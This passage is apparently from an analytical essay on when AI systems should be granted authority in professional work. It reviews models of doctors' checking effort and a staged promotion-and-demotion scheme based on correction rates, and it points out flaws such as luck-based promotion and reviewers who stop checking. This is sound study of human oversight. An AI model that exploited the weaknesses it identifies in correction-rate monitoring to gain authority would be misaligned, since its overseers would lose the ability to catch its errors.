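An AI that works half the time makes this employer worse off than having no AI. The result is extreme because the worker is perfect when he works alone, but the mechanism doesn't require a perfect worker. In the invented case, suppose the AI leaves ten of the 1,000 prescriptions undecided. A doctor who is as careful as before would get nine or ten of them right, while one whose effort has fallen to 1% would probably get none right.

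Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may prefer a less reliable AI, or even one biased against the worker's interests, because it keeps the worker trying hard. It would be wrong for a hospital to give patients worse recommendations to keep its doctors attentive, but planting simulated errors among the cases could have a similar effect without harming anyone. If the worker's aims differ enough from the employer's, however, the AI should have authority even though the worker will then put in less effort.

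Workers can also abruptly stop checking an AI's work, even without any psychological bias. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. In the model, a small change in his skill or the AI's can move him from checking to not checking. Suppose a check costs a doctor $5 of his time and catches 60% of errors, and that an uncaught error costs him $1,000 and the hospital $10,000. When the AI errs in 1% of cases, a check saves him $6 on average, which is more than it costs, so he checks. If a better AI errs in only 0.5% of cases, a check saves him $3, so he stops. The hospital's expected loss from uncaught errors then rises from $40 to $50 per case, even though the AI makes half as many errors.

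Neither model is a complete rule for granting authority. Both cover a single decision, so they can't account for a growing record or the loss of authority after a failure. In the main version of Athey and colleagues' model, the AI is also never confidently wrong, so the disagreement in the invented case couldn't arise. Still, the models show that a doctor's 950 correct decisions, made while working alone, may be a poor guide to how well he will supervise the AI.

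### Promotion one skill at a time

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose something closer to Utah's phases. An AI starts by observing a professional, then produces practice drafts, then drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally acts alone under monitoring. It has a separate level for each skill, so permission to renew blood-pressure tablets wouldn't extend to blood thinners. Weber and Taneja both work for Pheo, which presumably stands to gain if organisations adopt their design.

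Promotion depends mainly on the correction rate, the share of outputs that a human had to correct. Over a fixed number of outputs, this rate must be below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion. Demotion happens automatically when the correction rate gets too high or the work looks too unlike what the AI has handled before. The AI must then meet all the conditions again to be promoted again.

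This proposal treats lost authority more clearly than the others, but its promotion test has a flaw. An AI that needs no corrections from the start can never pass, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. A weaker AI can also pass by luck. With batches of 100 and a limit of 2%, an AI whose true correction rate is 5% would meet both conditions in about one check in nine.

In the invented case, if the doctor supervises the AI and corrects it whenever they disagree, he makes 60 corrections in 1,000 cases, and 50 of them are wrong. The AI's correction rate is then 6%, although its error rate is 1%. The system would also store his corrections as examples for the AI to follow, which would teach it his mistakes. Weber and Taneja want the AI to match a particular professional's standards, which makes sense for a coach's style of advice but less sense where there is a right answer and the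 AI finds it more often than the professional does.

Like Legion's pass marks, the correction rate counts a misspelt name as much as a fatal dose. Weber and Taneja do recognise that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting occasional test cases. These would matter most once the AI acts alone, since errors that nobody notices can't raise the correction rate and trigger a demotion.

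Their trial tested very little of this. They used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, one collection of professional material and a second AI as the judge, and reported no confidence intervals. On unfamiliar topics, the average quality score was 0.930, and it rose to 0.957 after the system switched to another way of generating answers, which is modest evidence that the system can recover some lost quality. They didn't test whether the promotion and demotion rules give authority to the right systems or take it away in time.
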